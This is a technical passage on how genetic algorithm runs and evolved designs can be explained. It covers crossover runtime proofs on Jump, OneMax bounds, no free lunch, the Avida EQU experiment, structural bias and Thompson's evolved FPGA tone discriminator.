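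Ordinary crossover can combine useful parts on H-IFF, but only if the population stays diverse and the bits of each block lie next to each other. When the bits' positions are shuffled, it can't combine the blocks effectively.

### Crossing a gap

The best-studied mathematical evidence for crossover concerns a problem called Jump. It has strings of n bits and a gap of width k. If m is the number of ones in a string, its score is

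m + k, if m is at most n − k or equal to n

n − m, otherwise

With n = 10 and k = 3, a string with seven ones scores 10, one with eight scores 2, one with nine scores 1, and one with ten scores 13. A search easily reaches the strings with n − k ones, which theorists call the plateau. It then has to turn all k remaining zeros into ones without passing through the low-scoring strings.

At the usual mutation rate of 1/n, the chance of flipping exactly those k bits and no others is

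(1/n)^k · (1 − 1/n)^(n − k)

The second factor is never much below 1/e, or 0.37, so the expected waiting time is of order n^k. With n = 100 and k = 3, it is about 2.7 million attempts.

Crossover can be much faster. The strings 0001111111 and 1110001111 are both on the plateau, but their zeros are in different places, so they differ at six positions. Uniform crossover picks the 1 at all six with probability (1/2)^6 = 1/64. For a gap of width k, the probability is 4^−k, regardless of string length.

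The difficulty is getting two such parents. With n = 100 and k = 3, two plateau strings drawn independently would have no zeros in the same position 91 percent of the time. But members of a population are related, and many are nearly identical. Most of the theory is about whether enough differences between them build up and survive.

Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover can help in 2002, but it applied only when crossover was far rarer than in practice. Later work studies the (μ+1) genetic algorithm, which has a population of μ strings and makes one child at a time. The child replaces one of the worst strings if its score is at least as high. In *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023), Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues proved that diversity in this algorithm lasts for a time that grows exponentially with μ. They used this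 to show that the algorithm is faster than mutation alone by a factor of order n.

*A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) proves a far greater speedup for a variant in which each pair of parents has several children and only the best one can enter the population. It shows that the population on the plateau becomes almost as diverse as possible. In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026), the algorithm makes one child per crossover but favours the two most different strings as parents.

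The table leaves out constant factors, so even a hundredfold difference means little. The figures for the variant with several children are calculated for 5,000 strings and a crossover probability of 0.2.

| Algorithm | Order of the proved time | n = 1,000, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | n^k | 10^15 |
| Ordinary (μ+1) algorithm (Doerr and colleagues) | n^(k − 1) | 10^12 |
| Most different parents (Opris and Antipov) | k · 4^k · n · log n | 5 × 10^7 |
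| Several children per pair (Opris and colleagues) | μ · n · log k + 4^k/p_c | 10^7 |
| Best methods that actively protect diversity | 4^k + n · log n | 10^4 |

The first row gives the time that standard mutation-only algorithms need, up to a constant factor. The row for the ordinary algorithm gives only an upper limit, and Opris and colleagues note that experiments suggest the algorithm is much faster than anyone has proved. The last row gives the best possible time for a large class of evolutionary algorithms.

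All these proofs depend on diversity more than on building blocks. Jump is not a case of gradual assembly, even if each 1 is called a one-bit building block, because each plateau string already has nearly all of the ones, and a child that combines only some of the missing ones scores much worse than its parents. Crossover helps there because the parents lack different bits. In *How Crossover Helps in Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, Kötzing, Sudholt and Theile found drastic speedups when they shuffled the bits of strings without changing their scores, to imitate lineages that had evolved separately. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* is closer to the original hypothesis. It treats each bit as a building block and proves that crossover helps even when the score is just the number of ones.

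Until recently, most proofs about Jump relied on mutation for diversity and assumed that crossover contributed nothing until the last step. Opris and Antipov show that crossover can also help create diversity. In their algorithm, mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings further apart than any existing pair. Crossover between the most distant parents then creates more pairs at that distance, so the population is less likely to lose that distance before mutation increases it again.

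*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that successful crossover generally reduces diversity, a difficulty that doesn't affect Jump because the first success ends the run. In a problem with many gaps, the successful child's descendants could take over the population and leave too little variety to cross the next gap, much as hitchhiking did on R1.

### Burjorjee's alternative

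Since 2008, Keki Burjorjee has offered a rival explanation. On this account, a genetic algorithm finds small groups of genes whose values raise the average score while the rest of the string varies. Selection spreads those values through nearly the whole population, which makes the effects of other groups easier to detect, and the process repeats. The genes in a group can be far apart, and the algorithm doesn't have to join short blocks into longer ones.

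Crossover's purpose here is to mix each group of genes with many different backgrounds, so that selection responds to the group's average effect rather than to the other genes in a few lucky strings. The search therefore makes progress by losing variety at some positions, although hitchhiking can still spread the wrong values through the whole population.

The two explanations differ about uniform crossover. It easily separates neighbouring genes, so it should be bad at preserving short building blocks but good at mixing backgrounds. Belding notes that it works very well on some problems. This fits Burjorjee's account, but crossover could also be working as a macromutation. Burjorjee's mechanism would fail on Trap5, where the values with the best average effect at first are wrong.

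### Testing a practical problem

Suppose a company schedules its factory with a genetic algorithm and wants to know whether crossover combines parts of good schedules. It could start by running four methods with the same number of evaluations: the usual algorithm, the same algorithm with each schedule crossed with a randomly generated one, a well-tuned version that uses only mutation, and a hill climber that accepts equally good schedules and perhaps slightly worse ones. Each method needs many runs with different random seeds. If crossover with randomly generated schedules does just as well as the usual algorithm, exchanging parts of good schedules isn't what makes the search work.

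If ordinary crossover does better, the company should repeat the comparison with random partners that differ from the first parent in as many genes as its usual partner would, so that ordinary crossover no longer has the advantage of making smaller changes. The company could also rearrange the genes once, in the same way for every schedule. If one-point crossover then gets much worse while uniform crossover performs as before, the useful parts probably consist of neighbouring genes.

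The most direct evidence would come from the trace. A researcher could find the crossovers in the final schedule's ancestry where the child scored higher than both parents, then test each parent's contribution by putting it into many other schedules. If both contributions usually help on their own, crossover has joined useful parts. If they help only together, the case is more like Jump.

It can be hard to measure how quickly crossover combines useful parts, even when the parts are known. Mitchell and colleagues knew all the parts of their first Royal Road function and timed how long two eight-bit blocks took to combine after both had appeared. The average was 179 generations. It fell to 118 when they counted only blocks that lasted at least ten generations, because many blocks had appeared briefly, vanished and had to be found again. With a factory schedule, the researcher would also have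 to work out what the parts are.

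## Does chance itself prevent explanation?

In the four-string example, a random draw changed the leading 1 in one copy of the best string. The program would have drawn the same number even if that 1 had been useless, so there is no deeper reason for the change. If understanding a run required such a reason for every mutation, nobody could understand any run.

People who ask about a run usually want to know why the search found a good solution or got stuck at a poor one. These questions can have answers even if the individual mutations have no explanation. Similarly, a casino owner can easily explain why the roulette tables made money over the year without being able to explain why a ball landed on 17.

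### Repeating a run exactly

The formula behind a program's random numbers often multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, divides by a third and keeps the remainder. A toy version is

next = remainder of (5 × last + 3) ÷ 16

With a seed of 7, the random number generator produces 6, 1, 8 and 11, and dividing these by 16 gives 0.38, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.69. If a program uses these numbers to mutate four bits at a rate of 0.125, it flips each bit whose number is below 0.125, so only the second bit flips. With a seed of 8, the numbers are 0.69, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.75, and no bit flips.

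The flip can be explained completely by arithmetic, because 5 × 6 + 3 is 33, which leaves a remainder of 1. But this explanation doesn't help anyone understand the search, since it would be just as true if the bit encoded something else or had the opposite effect on the score.

Real generators work with much larger numbers. The genetic algorithm that Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2014) tested in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* used the standard Java generator, which repeats itself only after about 2.8 × 10^14 draws, and took its seed from the computer's clock. Anyone who stores the seed can repeat a run exactly, as long as the program and its settings stay the same. Without the seed, the run usually can't be repeated. Some devices take random numbers from a physical source such as atmospheric noise. These have no seed, so repeating a run would require storing every number.

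Repeating a run exactly can recreate a trace that nobody saved, and it lets other people check a reported result. But it only reproduces the same events, so someone who didn't understand them the first time learns nothing new.

According to Zhou and colleagues, a hill climber that always takes the best available step is easier to interpret than a random or population-based search because it is deterministic and follows a single path. Determinism can't be the whole reason, since a genetic algorithm with a stored seed is deterministic too. The hill climber is easier to follow mainly because each move has a reason that refers to the problem, namely that no other available move was better.

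A stored seed would be more helpful if a researcher could change one thing and keep everything else the same, but this is difficult. Suppose someone repeats the four-string example with the same seed but raises the crossover probability from 0.7 to 0.9. The second pair, B and C, drew 0.82, so it now crosses, and the program needs an extra random number to choose the cut. It takes the next number in the sequence, which previously decided the first bit of string E, so every later decision uses the number one place further along. String E now flips its fifth bit instead of its sixth and scores 5 instead of 3, even though it comes from a different pair, B and D. A programmer can reduce this problem by using a separate random number generator for each kind of decision. Researchers usually don't try to match the draws and instead compare many runs of each version.

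### When chance follows a law

The average over many runs can be very predictable. The scoring rule in the four-string example, which counts the ones, is a standard test problem called OneMax. The simplest evolutionary algorithm for it keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy unless the copy scores lower. In *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, Doerr (2018) goes through the standard calculation of how long this algorithm takes to reach the highest score.

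Suppose the string has i ones, and therefore n − i zeros. The score rises if one of the zeros flips and no other bit does. The probability of this is

(n − i) · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1) ≥ (n − i)/(e · n)

because the last factor on the left is never less than 1/e. An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so the search spends at most e · n/(n − i) steps on average at this score. The score never falls, so the search never has to repeat a level. Adding up the levels from 0 to n − 1 gives a total of at most

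e · n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = e · n · H_n

where H_n is the nth harmonic number. For n = 100, H_n is 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations.

This is somewhat too high, because a random string already has about 50 ones and some steps gain more than one. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, derive a much more precise average:

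e · n · ln n − 1.89n + ½ · e · ln n + 0.60

For 100 bits, this is about 1,069 evaluations.

The calculation also explains why a chart of the scores shows improvements coming quickly at first and then becoming rare. The search needs at most 5.4 steps on average to improve when 50 zeros are left, but about 270 when only one is left, which is a quarter of the average run. The search can look stuck during those last steps, although it can still improve if one particular bit flips. Only the random draws explain why, for example, the 37th bit was the last to become a 1, because every position had the same chance of being last.

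Individual runs still vary a lot. According to the distribution that Hwang and colleagues derive for long strings, about 90 percent of runs on 100 bits should take between roughly 600 and 1,700 steps. Doerr proves that the chance of needing at least (1 + δ) · e · n · ln n steps is at most n^−δ. So for 100 bits, at most one run in 100 needs more than about 2,504 steps, and at most one in a million needs more than about 5,007. A programming error would therefore explain a run of 6,000 steps much better than bad luck would.

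OneMax is unusually easy. Doerr also gives a short proof that no problem with a single best string is easier for algorithms that rely on this kind of mutation. Keeping a population doesn't help much on OneMax unless the algorithm also uses crossover. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) proves a lower bound on the time every mutation-based algorithm needs, and this bound is very close to the upper bound for the one-parent version. The results on Jump are laws of the same kind for a harder problem, but the theorists knew the complete structure of that problem too.

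### An exact model and its size

A complete genetic algorithm can be described exactly. *Modeling genetic algorithms with Markov chains* (Nix and Vose, 1992) treats the algorithm as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. Here a state is a whole population. The paper combines selection, crossover and mutation into one table, which gives the probability of moving from each possible population to every other in one generation.

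The smallest case has two strings of one bit each. Suppose a 1 has fitness 3, a 0 has fitness 1 and the mutation rate is 0.1. If the population has one of each, fitness-proportionate selection picks the 1 with probability 0.75. After mutation, a child is a 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Both children are 1s with probability 0.7², or 0.49. The same kind of calculation gives the other transition probabilities.

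| Population now | Next: 0 and 0 | Next: 0 and 1 | Next: 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Anyone can use this table to calculate how likely each population is after any number of generations. In the long run, both strings are ones 62 percent of the time and both are zeros 14 percent of the time. Randomness doesn't prevent this calculation, because the model includes every possible outcome of every draw.

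The difficulty is the number of possible populations. With N strings of L bits, it is the number of ways to choose N strings from 2^L when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter:

(N + 2^L − 1)! / (N! · (2^L − 1)!)

| Population | Possible populations |
|---|---|
| 2 strings of 1 bit | 3 |
| 4 strings of 3 bits | 330 |
| 4 strings of 8 bits | 183 million |
| 10 strings of 8 bits | 4 × 10^17 |
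| 50 strings of 50 bits | about 10^688 |

The table of probabilities has a row and a column for every possible population. Even for the four-string example, which is small enough to work through by hand, it would have more than 10^16 entries.

A faster computer would help only a little, and the entries alone wouldn't be an explanation anyway. In the smallest case, the population usually contains two ones because a 1 scores three times as much as a 0, which a reader can see from the scoring rule without the table. With 330 populations, somebody would have to summarise the 108,900 probabilities before they were useful to a person. Wolfram's complete map of evolutionary paths has the same weakness.

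### Success depends on the problem

The bound for OneMax depends on the fact that turning any 0 into a 1 improves fitness. The no free lunch theorem rules out explaining success only by how genetic algorithms work, without such facts about the problem.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems does worse on another. All search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. The comparison counts each candidate only the first time an algorithm tries it.

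An example with three candidates shows why. Suppose A, B and C can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible scoring rules, and a search tries A first. Four of the eight rules fit whatever score A gets. Two of those four give B a 1, and two give C a 1. A's score therefore doesn't help the search choose between B and C, and no method of choosing the next candidate does better on average than any other. The same is true at every later step and with any number of candidates.

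One seemingly absurd consequence, described in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), is that a search that moves towards worse scores does as well over all scoring rules as an ordinary hill climber. This holds when each win of one search over the other counts in proportion to its size.

Practical problems are not a random sample of all scoring rules, and Wolpert doesn't claim that they are. How well an algorithm does on average is

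Σ P(f) · (performance on f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting the scoring rule f. An algorithm is good if it does well on the rules that people are likely to give it. Wolpert adds that pointing out that real problems are special doesn't show that any particular algorithm suits them. A user also has to say how they are special, and why that helps.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If every rule in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any rule's scores among the candidates gives another rule in the set. They argue that practical classes of problems are unlikely to have this property. For example, if you shuffle the lengths of a set of delivery routes, the new lengths no longer correspond to any map.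 *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorems hold for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

Shuffling a problem's scores shows how much of the explanation comes from the problem. Take OneMax with 100 bits and reassign its scores to the strings at random. The scores are the same, with one best string, but similar strings no longer have similar scores. Averaged over all the shuffles, any search that avoids repeats needs about 6 × 10^29 evaluations to find the best string. The one-parent algorithm needed about 1,069 before the shuffle, and the algorithm has not changed. The average after shuffling is the same whether or not the search uses random numbers, because the theorem also covers deterministic algorithms.

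The theorem doesn't prevent people from explaining why a search succeeded. But an explanation that mentions only selection, crossover and mutation must be incomplete, because it would apply equally to the shuffled problem, where the search fails. Using the schema theorem to explain success has the same flaw.

### Fifty populations with complete records

A famous experiment shows how much people can learn from a complete record and many repetitions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), the evolving candidates were short computer programs that copied themselves inside a software system called Avida. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Copies initially had an average of 0.225 mutations each, and every new program replaced an existing one.

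A program that could perform one of nine logical operations got extra computing time, so it copied itself faster. The reward was largest for the most complex operation, EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and no single mutation could make the original program perform even the simplest of the nine operations.

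Unlike a standard genetic algorithm, Avida has programs that reproduce without crossover and survive by copying themselves quickly rather than by winning a tournament. The lack of crossover makes explanation easier, because every program has one parent and a single line of ancestors.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations, which differed only in their random seeds. The researchers studied one population closely, counting each birth that changed the program as a step. EQU appeared at the 111th step in the winning line of descent. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness only slightly, but two cut it by more than half.

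One of these two was step 110, immediately before EQU appeared. It destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded operations. Only two programs ever had this damaged genotype, but one of them produced the child that could perform EQU. The record alone can't show whether the damage was necessary, because the mutation could just as well have been a hitchhiker that happened to occur just before EQU. Lenski and colleagues tested this by undoing step 110 in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so a mutation that was very harmful when it occurred was essential to EQU.

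They then checked the step before EQU in all 23 successful populations. It had been harmful in five, and undoing it destroyed EQU in three of those. This is sign epistasis in a real search, and a list of the mutations that raised the score would not have shown it.

Comparing repeated runs explains why EQU evolved at all. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU and not the simpler operations, it evolved in 0 of 50 populations, although these populations tested more genotypes on average than the others. They also tried 36 versions in which one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every operation was rewarded. The difference could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so its evolution depended on having some simpler operations to build on, but not on any particular one.

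The analysis of the first program that performed EQU supports this. The program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank stopped it from performing EQU. It also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. The ability to perform EQU came mostly from parts that had already spread because they were useful for something else.

The routes to EQU ranged from 51 to 721 steps, although 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough. Losing NAND was important in one lineage, but the other runs show that it was important only there. Someone who had seen only that run might have taken the loss for an important stage in the evolution of EQU generally. Researchers can explain how EQU arose in one population by undoing some of the mutations in a single record, but to explain why it tends to arise, they need many runs and must change the rewards.

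### Causes that look like chance

People sometimes attribute to chance an effect that the algorithm caused. Suppose a search keeps finishing near the middle of the range it is allowed to explore. The best solutions may be there, or the algorithm may tend to go there whatever the problem. Kononova and colleagues call such a tendency structural bias. They compare it to a tilted pinball machine, where the player still affects the ball but it keeps rolling towards the lower side.

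They test for bias with a fitness function, f0, that gives every candidate a random score between 0 and 1, regardless of its genes. No region of the search space is better than any other, so over many runs an unbiased algorithm should finish equally often in all of them.

They ran an ordinary genetic algorithm on f0, with 30 genes that could each take any value from 0 to 1. They did 50 runs at each population size, with 300,000 evaluations per run. With five candidates in the population, the best final candidates were spread fairly evenly. With 100, they were clearly clustered in the middle, away from the edges. The larger population made the bias worse, even though many people use large populations to keep a search varied.

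The crossover rule explains at least part of this. For each gene, the child's value was

x₁ + α · (x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the parents' values and α is a random number between −0.25 and 1.25. If the parents are independent and their values have variance V, the child's variance is the average of (1 − α)² + α², multiplied by V. This comes to 0.875V. Each round of crossover therefore makes the population about 12 percent less spread out, and after ten rounds only 26 percent of the variance is left. Mutation was too weak to make up for this. The candidates draw together around the population's average, and in a random population of 100 that average is typically within 0.03 of the middle. With only five candidates, it is typically off by about 0.13, and later chance events move it further.

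With the wider blend crossover described earlier, where parents with values of 2 and 4 can have a child anywhere from 1 to 5, the same calculation gives 1.17V, so the population would tend to spread outwards instead.

Kononova and colleagues also considered whether the random number generator was the cause. Generators of this kind have known flaws. For instance, if a program uses consecutive numbers as the coordinates of points in 30 dimensions, all the points lie on a small number of planes. The researchers compared the generator's output with numbers from atmospheric noise, looking for correlations that could produce such a pattern, and saw no significant difference.

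Later researchers automated the test with a program called the BIAS toolbox, which applies 39 statistical tests to the final positions from many runs on f0. It has found bias in many leading algorithms, most often towards the centre or the edges. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck, van Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolbox and extends the method to problems with two scores, using 11 test problems with random scores.

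These tests are a good way to catch a false explanation. If an engineer's search always ends near the middle of the range, and also does so on f0, its result is weak evidence that the best designs are there. But bias on f0 doesn't show that a particular result is wrong, because the scores on a real problem may be informative enough to overcome the bias. Kononova and colleagues found that the effects of bias were more apparent on difficult problems.

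### Telling luck from other causes

Researchers could find out how much of a particular outcome was luck by saving the population at several points in the run and restarting from each one with new seeds. In the earlier two-gene problem, where 00 scores 2 and 11 scores 3, suppose a run ended with 00. If 95 of 100 restarts from its first population also end with 00, the starting population explains most of the outcome. If only about half do, it doesn't, and the researcher should look at later generations.

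Suppose 50 percent of restarts from generation 10 end with 00, but 90 percent of restarts from generation 12 do. Something important probably happened in between. With 100 restarts, the margin of error on a share near 50 percent is about 10 points either way, so a 40-point jump would be easy to detect. The researcher can then undo the mutations and crossovers of those two generations one at a time, as Lenski and colleagues did with step 110, and restart again to see which made the difference.

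To explain why the algorithm usually succeeds on a problem, a researcher has to change the problem and the settings. They could remove some of the rewards, or shuffle some of the scores, and see when the search begins to fail. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) automates the study of settings by running many versions of an algorithm on 24 test functions. Its estimates of each setting's contribution should come with a comparison of runs that differ only in their random seed. If two runs with identical settings differ as much as two runs with different settings, the settings explain little about any single run.

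All this takes a lot of computing. Restarting 100 times from each of ten saved populations means 1,000 partial runs, which is easy if a candidate takes a millisecond to score but impractical if it takes an hour. The share of restarts with the same ending may also rise slowly through the whole run, without ever jumping. In that case there is no decisive event to find, because the outcome results from many small accidents that each made it slightly more likely.

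## Can an evolved design be explained afterwards?

A company that uses an evolved circuit or scheduling rule needs to know how it works, or at least when it is likely to fail, even if the company doesn't care how the search found it. The company has to learn this by studying the product itself, and how hard that is depends a great deal on what the product is made of.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

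The most famous hard case is a circuit that a genetic algorithm designed in the mid-1990s, which Thompson describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The algorithm worked directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a square wave of 1,000 cycles a second (1 kHz) from one of 10,000 (10 kHz). Ideally, its output would go to 5 volts for one wave and 0 volts for the other.

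Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock signal or with outside components that charge at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and each of those 100 cells responds in less than 5 nanoseconds. Even a signal that passed through every cell in turn would come out within half a microsecond, while a single high pulse of the faster tone lasts 50 microseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

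The genotype had 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. Those 18 bits determined which signals the cell took from its four neighbours, which logical function it applied to them, and what it passed on in each direction. The algorithm was quite ordinary. It had a population of 50, copied the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, and filled the other 49 places by rank selection, with a crossover probability of 0.7 and an average of 2.7 mutations per genotype.

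To score a candidate, the program loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each tone. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

|k₁ · (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (total for the 10 kHz tones)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high voltage for either tone. Thompson adjusted k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. Without this adjustment, tiny measurement effects gave such circuits a small score, and the search never found better ones. Earlier experiments had also failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which gave too little credit for small improvements.

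Each evaluation took about five seconds, so testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The table shows the best circuit from each generation.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| First | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
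| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady at 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady at 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady at 0 V | Steady at 5 V |

Nothing visible changed in the last thousand or so generations, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final design. Earlier progress was uneven. By generation 1,100 the search had nearly perfected the response to one tone, but 300 generations later it had lost that response. The genotypes had also become very similar before fitness began to rise, so crossover can't have been combining many different parts.

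### Odd features of the result

The finished circuit was a tangle of feedback loops with no modules. This didn't surprise Thompson, because nothing in the encoding favoured modules. Tracing every path that led to the output showed that only about half of the cells and wires could affect it.

Thompson then tried clamping, which means fixing a cell's output at 0 or 1 to see whether the circuit still works. A program clamped cells at random and kept each clamp that did no harm. This failed in one corner of the array, where each cell had too little influence for the test to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson had to settle those cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. In the end, 32 cells were enough for the circuit to work.

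Some cells mattered even though no path connected them to the output. Clamping most of these "grey cells" (their colour in the diagram) caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but one was much more important. Two active connections ran through it, and although the output of its own logic function was not connected to anything, clamping that output severely impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that the grey cells affected the circuit through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

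The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. A different member of the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new location, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

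The circuit was less sensitive to temperature than people often suppose. It worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees Celsius, the range it had been exposed to during evolution. Outside that range, the frequency at which the output switched moved up or down. With the chip at 43 degrees, for example, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer quite steady. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, overstates this sensitivity when it describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

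### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson and Paul Layzell published a much deeper analysis in 1999, largely for a practical reason. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a search that tests each candidate for a few seconds can't detect this. Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether analysis could rule out such a change in a circuit this strange.

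Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may have no functional decomposition, meaning that nobody can divide it into parts with separate jobs. A digital clock can be divided this way because people designed it with one part to keep a steady beat, another to count the beats and a third to drive the display. Thompson had pointed out that human designers break a system into small parts and restrict how the parts interact because they otherwise couldn't work out what it would do. A genetic algorithm doesn't need these restrictions because it only measures the behaviour of the whole system. Thompson and Layzell therefore replaced the general question of how the evolved circuit works with narrower ones, such as whether its behaviour could drift over time.

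The analysis began with a drawing of the circuit that treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate. This was a deliberate simplification, because the feedback loops broke the usual rules of digital design. The drawing had three parts, labelled A, B and C. When the input is high, certain gates in A and B block all the loops there. (An AND gate with one input at 0, for instance, outputs 0 whatever its other input is.) Everything in A and B should then stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

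Next, the researchers varied the input. The output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low, and it settled within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit also responded correctly to a single high pulse, although evolution had never required this. So the circuit measures the length of each high pulse, 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But according to the logic diagram, the circuit is inactive for nearly all of that time.

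Measurements confirmed this. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell also connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these probes stopped the circuit working, but they were able to observe at least one point in every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and they saw no activity during a pulse. Very brief glitches might have circulated without reaching the pin, so they built a small glitch detector from two spare cells, and it found none.

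The researchers simulated the circuit on a computer, but the simulation never reproduced its success, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances widely. In the simulation, too, everything became static within tens of nanoseconds. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate small chips, imitating the FPGA's internal structure and relative delays, and that version also failed. These failures suggest that the timing depends on some physical property of the original chip that neither the diagram nor the copies included.

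Thompson and Layzell also used the evolutionary record, going back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. A stored lineage can thus add to what is learned from the final circuit, which in this case hid these simple oscillations behind a steady output.

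Thompson and Layzell could then explain most of how the circuit works. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output, and C then holds it. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated what B and C do. The result depends on very precise delays in the signals from A. The grey cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells. This partly explained the cells' influence.

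Thompson and Layzell still could not explain how part A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out circulating signals, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

They could still argue that the circuit would keep working. Every high half of the input wave forces all the logic back to the same fixed state. At 1 kHz this happens a thousand times a second, so problems that build up slowly have little chance to develop. The argument has a gap, because the unexplained effect must survive this reset to carry information about the pulse's length. But the circuit could classify a single pulse with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which suggests that little carries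 over from one pulse to the next. The argument doesn't cover ageing of the chip.

The circuit can be partly broken down by function, since B and C have jobs that a person can describe. Only the timing has no component of its own. That is a fairly good result for a circuit that its analysts considered perhaps the strangest anyone had evolved, but it took two specialists and a whole range of techniques to explain this much about 32 cells.

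### The popular version, and later attempts

Popular accounts often leave out the analysis. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked", eight years after Thompson and Layzell had explained most of it. The article also gives the number of working cells as 37 instead of 32, and says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells stopped the circuit from working, whereas Thompson found that disabling some of them had only a small effect.

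For years nobody could easily repeat the experiment, because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and makers of later FPGAs kept secret which bits controlled what. Engineers eventually worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to evolve circuits without a clock. (This is not the Whitley who wrote the 1994 tutorial.) A hand-made oscillator loaded onto four chips of the same model ranged in frequency from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second, but an evolved one produced no output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. Heating the evolved oscillator's original chip to 62 degrees raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though it recovered when the chip cooled.

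In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40. Their set-up could test circuits far faster because it could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often per second as earlier approaches. *Evolution in Materio* reports a looser version of the experiment, in which the search configured a physical material instead of a logic chip and had to separate 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one succeeded.

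These experiments show that Thompson's result was not a fluke. They can't identify the unknown timing effect, though, because a circuit on different hardware may keep time differently.

### Products that people can read

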